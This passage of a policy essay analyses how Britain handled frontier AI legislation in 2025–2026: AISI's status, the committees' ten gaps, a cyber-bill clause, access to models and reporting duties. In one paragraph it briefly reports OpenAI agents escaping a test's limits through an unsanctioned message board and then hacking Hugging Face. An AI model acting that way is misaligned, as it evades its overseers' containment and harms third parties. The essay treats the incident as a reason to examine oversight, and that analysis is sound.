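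Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. Olney urged her to put AISI on a statutory footing and give it regulatory powers, which went well beyond Kyle's plan. Ministers instead began to talk more about what they already had without a new law. In November a peer asked whether the lessons of testing would inform future legislation, and the minister answered that AISI existed to provide exactly this kind of evidence and had tested more than 30 frontier models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*). In December another minister told MPs that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), which had been the Conservatives' position in 2023. This doesn't rule out a frontier law, since the models Labour had promised to regulate were only a small minority, but by then ministers were much readier to talk about regulation at the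 point of use than about a law for those models.

Kyle's wider bill had been delayed until the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, but that speech contained no AI bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), it did include a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let ministers temporarily relax existing rules, under strict controls, so that companies could test new products, including AI. The office denied that this was deregulation. It argued for the bill by saying that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. This is a weak argument against a frontier AI law, which would have applied to a few very large developers and not to start-ups.

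A week later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs how the government was making sure that companies developed AI responsibly. According to Westminster Brief, he listed regulation at the point of use, AISI, and a growing industry of firms that check AI systems. He did not list binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers new powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly against harm from illegal AI-generated content. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that ministers had not used these powers by October and that the government had introduced no law to carry out the manifesto promise on powerful models.

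### Compatibility with American and EU rules

The Conservatives had talked openly about making British rules compatible with other countries'. Labour publicly justified waiting mainly on grounds of growth, while unnamed sources disclosed its wish to align with Washington. The fullest argument for compatibility in these years came from outside government, from the Tony Blair Institute. It wanted British law to be consistent with both American and EU rules, and proposed that AISI should not repeat safety tests that another signatory of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations had already carried out. It thought early 2025 would be the ideal time to introduce the bill, after the American election but before the EU finished its code of practice for general-purpose models, so that Britain could still influence the code.

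That advice made sense in September 2024, but once President Trump had revoked the American threshold, Britain could no longer follow both the US and the EU. Copying the EU would have risked annoying the White House, while following the US, which had just scrapped its reporting duty, would have meant having none. Ministers could have addressed the concern about duplicated work by accepting the reports and test results that developers prepared for other governments, as the Institute suggested. But that would not have solved the diplomatic problem of American hostility to regulation itself.

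The practical argument for waiting also grew weaker. Once California's SB 53 was in force, similar British duties would have added little to the largest developers' work. The technology agreement that Britain and the United States signed in September 2025 was a non-binding memorandum, so it could not have stopped Parliament from passing a frontier AI law. The 2026 King's Speech included a European Partnership Bill to strengthen ties with the EU, which was about to start enforcing its own rules on the most powerful models. Closer ties with the EU were at least as strong a reason to legislate as American disapproval was to hold back.

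### The end of the technology department

In September 2026 the *Guardian* reported that the government had been working on compulsory testing of models before release and that this work lapsed in Starmer's last months in office. If so, the government kept working on the main idea of the 2024 bill for some time after ministers stopped talking about it in public.

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026. Within a week, according to Ball (2026) in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, he had spread responsibility for technology policy across the government and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the bill since the election. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still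 not been assigned to other departments. AISI, which Kyle had planned to make independent of the department, still had no statutory footing of its own.

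## Autumn 2026: new demands for a law and the government's refusal

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, who still chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents. She also asked whether the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were enough or was considering "additional statutory requirements".

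A law that applied only when a company sold a model in Britain could easily have missed this incident, because it happened during a test. Duties based on a compute threshold can begin earlier, when a company trains the model, and could have included reporting what the agents did, but Britain had neither kind of law.

### Two committees call for a law

Ten days after Onwurah's letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee was concerned with harms that were already happening, such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. It complained that AI developers could pass liability to the less powerful organisations that use their systems. The Conservatives had described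 the same gap in February 2024 with their example of an accountancy firm and a biased recruitment tool. The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers, and the government had two months to reply, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

Such a bill would not need a compute threshold. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate other uses according to risk, and a small model can discriminate against job applicants just as a large one can.

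The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, concentrated on the most powerful models. It began on 13 October by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

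1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The state has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. There are too few controls on training, on containment and on how companies use models internally before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
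7. The state cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee's summary does not specify an amount of compute, or any other test, for deciding which developers new duties would cover. The "risk thresholds" in its first gap would instead set how much danger society accepts. The committee wanted the government to make that decision and answer for it in Parliament, whereas under the Seoul commitments each company had made it for itself.

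Parliament could close some of the gaps without a statutory trigger, for example by protecting whistleblowers at every AI company. But few people would want every start-up to submit evidence of safety before releasing a product, so a bill that closed the fifth gap would need a way to select the developers it covered. The Conservatives left the choice of method unfinished in 2024, and Peter Kyle never settled it in public.

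The committee thought that Britain might need five approaches together: targeted legislation against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also argued for regulation on grounds of economic growth, which is usually cited against it. Using OECD figures, it estimated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argued that this would not happen unless people trusted AI. This argument is plausible, but £38 billion is the top of the range, and the estimate does not measure how far trust depends on having a law.

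### What testing by agreement delivers

Closing the second gap, the lack of any power to obtain models, would change AISI's position most. The committee praised the institute's work and called it an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but objected that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

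A test of two OpenAI models shows what cooperation can achieve. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into its most difficult simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network, their safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the test gave the state the kind of information Rishi Sunak had wanted it to have when he set up the institute.

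Turning the safeguards off matters because a tester with only the public version of a model may measure how often it refuses rather than what it can do. A law could require companies to supply a version without safeguards, but Parliament would have to include that requirement explicitly, and an unwilling company could still be slow to answer questions or fix problems. Compulsory access might therefore produce worse tests than willing cooperation, though it would still be better than no access.

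AISI said its result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities. If the two had disagreed, AISI could have published its findings and tried to persuade the company, but it could not have stopped a release.

The institute has also failed to get access to models more than once. In 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Greg Clark, the committee's chair at the time, wanted the next government to name the companies responsible, Wired-Gov reported.

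The more serious failure came in September 2026, when the US government ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, drawing on reporting by the *Telegraph* and the *Guardian*). The White House reversed the order in October after Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. In a written statement to MPs, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government "to retain access", and that AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not mention any interruption, but he had just repaired the relationship and would have had good reason to leave it out.

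A British power to demand models would not have solved this problem. British law would have required Anthropic to hand over the model while a White House order forbade it, and the company would almost certainly have obeyed the order. The power would be more useful against a company that refused for its own reasons, as seems to have happened in 2024. The September episode also weakens the opposite argument, that Britain keeps its access by not legislating, because Britain had no frontier AI law and still lost access.

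### A clause in the cyber bill

The government did not rule out all legislation. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, though he had no power to make them comply.

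Narayan was referring to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords and is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. He said ministers were considering how it could deal with AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, for instance by having organisations identify and report near misses. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment intended to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. After consultation with industry, ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation, which they make under powers in an Act.

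*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, reads the bill as much broader than a modest measure for hospitals and power companies. It argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to carry out tests, and penalise those that did not comply. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, or built something on a model whose weights anyone can download.

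If Smith is right, the clause gives Britain powers over frontier developers without a frontier AI law or a compute threshold. Those powers would depend on a model's place in the supply chain of an essential service. This is sensible for protecting a power station, where even an old and mediocre model can do damage if it controls something important. As frontier AI regulation, it has an obvious gap. It would not cover a company that trained the most capable model in the world but used it only internally, because no British essential service would depend on that model.

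The trigger would also be harder for developers to predict than a compute threshold, because a company can't know in advance which British utilities will adopt its model, and may never find out if it has published the weights.

Smith also objected to the procedure, because the government had added the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to scrutinise it properly. The complaint is fair, since the power's reach depends so heavily on later regulations. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament later that week, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

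### International agreement first

The government's general position was less settled than the clause might suggest. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Andy Burnham gave a clearer account on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister. Byrne asked him about companies using AI to improve AI without people closely involved. Burnham replied by reading from a letter AISI had sent him the day before (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development, though how far it would go was "highly uncertain". Burnham called it the start of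 "a new conversation about AI".

Burnham wanted countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

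The G20 is a reasonable forum for the compact because it includes the United States and China, where companies develop nearly all the leading models. But the compact would then need support from the Trump administration, which disagrees with much of it. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and companies had recently signed an accord on self-regulation in Washington, as Butcher notes. An agreement that satisfied Trump might well contain only more voluntary promises. If it were binding, Britain would probably need a law to put it into effect, and ministers would again have to decide which developers to cover.

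Waiting for a G20 agreement goes well beyond the interoperability that ministers had sought since 2023, because it requires the main AI powers to accept common principles before Britain makes rules of its own. Britain could achieve interoperability by making its rules compatible with those already in force in California and the EU.

### Reynolds's argument about access

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that a law would be counterproductive if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He said the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, so this was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow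 Frontier AI*). He added that it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

Losing access to the newest models would make Britain less safe if attackers had them, regardless of its laws. According to Narayan, the government had used frontier AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also accepted that most of the leading developers were outside British jurisdiction.

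Reynolds treated two kinds of access as one. British companies and public bodies need to use models once they are on sale, and AISI needs to test them beforehand. AISI's access is easier to lose, because a developer that stopped sending it models would give up only some free expert testing, while one that withdrew a product from Britain would lose its British customers. Officials seem to be worried about AISI's access. According to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites, they fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models. The Tony Blair Institute tried to address a similar worry in 2024 by proposing to keep AISI out of enforcement, but that may not help if companies or Washington object to any regulator at all.

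Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right that a country can regulate AI sold there without hosting its developer. The EU does this, and California passed SB 53 without waiting for the rest of the United States. But both have more bargaining power than Britain. The EU has more than six times as many people, and California is home to several of the leading companies, which can't easily leave. The success of their laws shows that one jurisdiction can act alone, but it is unclear how developers would treat a smaller market.

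The best available figures on delayed releases come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. According to Smith, it found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith uses the figures to argue that regulation is already slowing British access. They do not support Reynolds's case well, because Britain had delays without a frontier AI law and nearly nine in ten releases reached the EU without being delayed or withheld. Even the difference of four percentage points may have other causes, such as EU competition rules. However, the figures count minor updates and major new models equally, so the small percentage affected could include the most important models. Companies could also become more cautious now that the European Commission can fine them.

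Washington is a more serious threat to British access than the companies are. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models through an export directive, and in September it cut off AISI. A British law that annoyed the White House could lead to further restrictions. But Britain had no frontier AI law when either of these was imposed, so declining to legislate did not protect its access. Ministers who rely on goodwill alone have no other way to keep that access when the goodwill ends.

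Reynolds's argument is also hard to reconcile with the October clause. If a legal duty to test could cause Britain to lose access to frontier models, so could a power to impose tests on foreign developers. Perhaps the clause is narrower than Smith believes. Or ministers may think companies will tolerate a power held in reserve for essential services but not a general duty that applies to every new model. That distinction would be reasonable, but it would also mean that Britain could pass some legislation on foreign developers without losing access.

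### Reporting instead of testing

Reynolds reportedly objected to making tests compulsory before release. Parliament could set a compute threshold without requiring such tests. For example, it could require a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and does business in Britain to notify the government, send it a safety framework and report serious incidents. The company would not have to hand over the model or delay its release.

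The argument about access is much weaker against a duty like this. Few companies would be affected, and Britain could accept the documents they already prepare for California. A company would have little commercial reason to give up the British market to avoid sending an existing report to one more government.

Developers could reasonably object that a reporting law might lead to a stricter one, or that confidential information might leak. The US government might object to even a light foreign law aimed at American companies. These drawbacks are real but smaller than the ones Reynolds described, and British ministers could reduce them by using California's definitions and deadlines.

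It is less clear how much Britain would gain. Anyone can already read the safety frameworks and transparency reports that companies publish under SB 53. The law would add incident reports and summaries of the risks of models that companies use only internally, which developers now send to the Californian authorities. Those summaries may be the most valuable part, given what AISI told Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models. The law would close the sixth of the committee's ten gaps and part of the fourth. It would not help AISI get access to models, for which Britain would still depend on the companies and on Washington.
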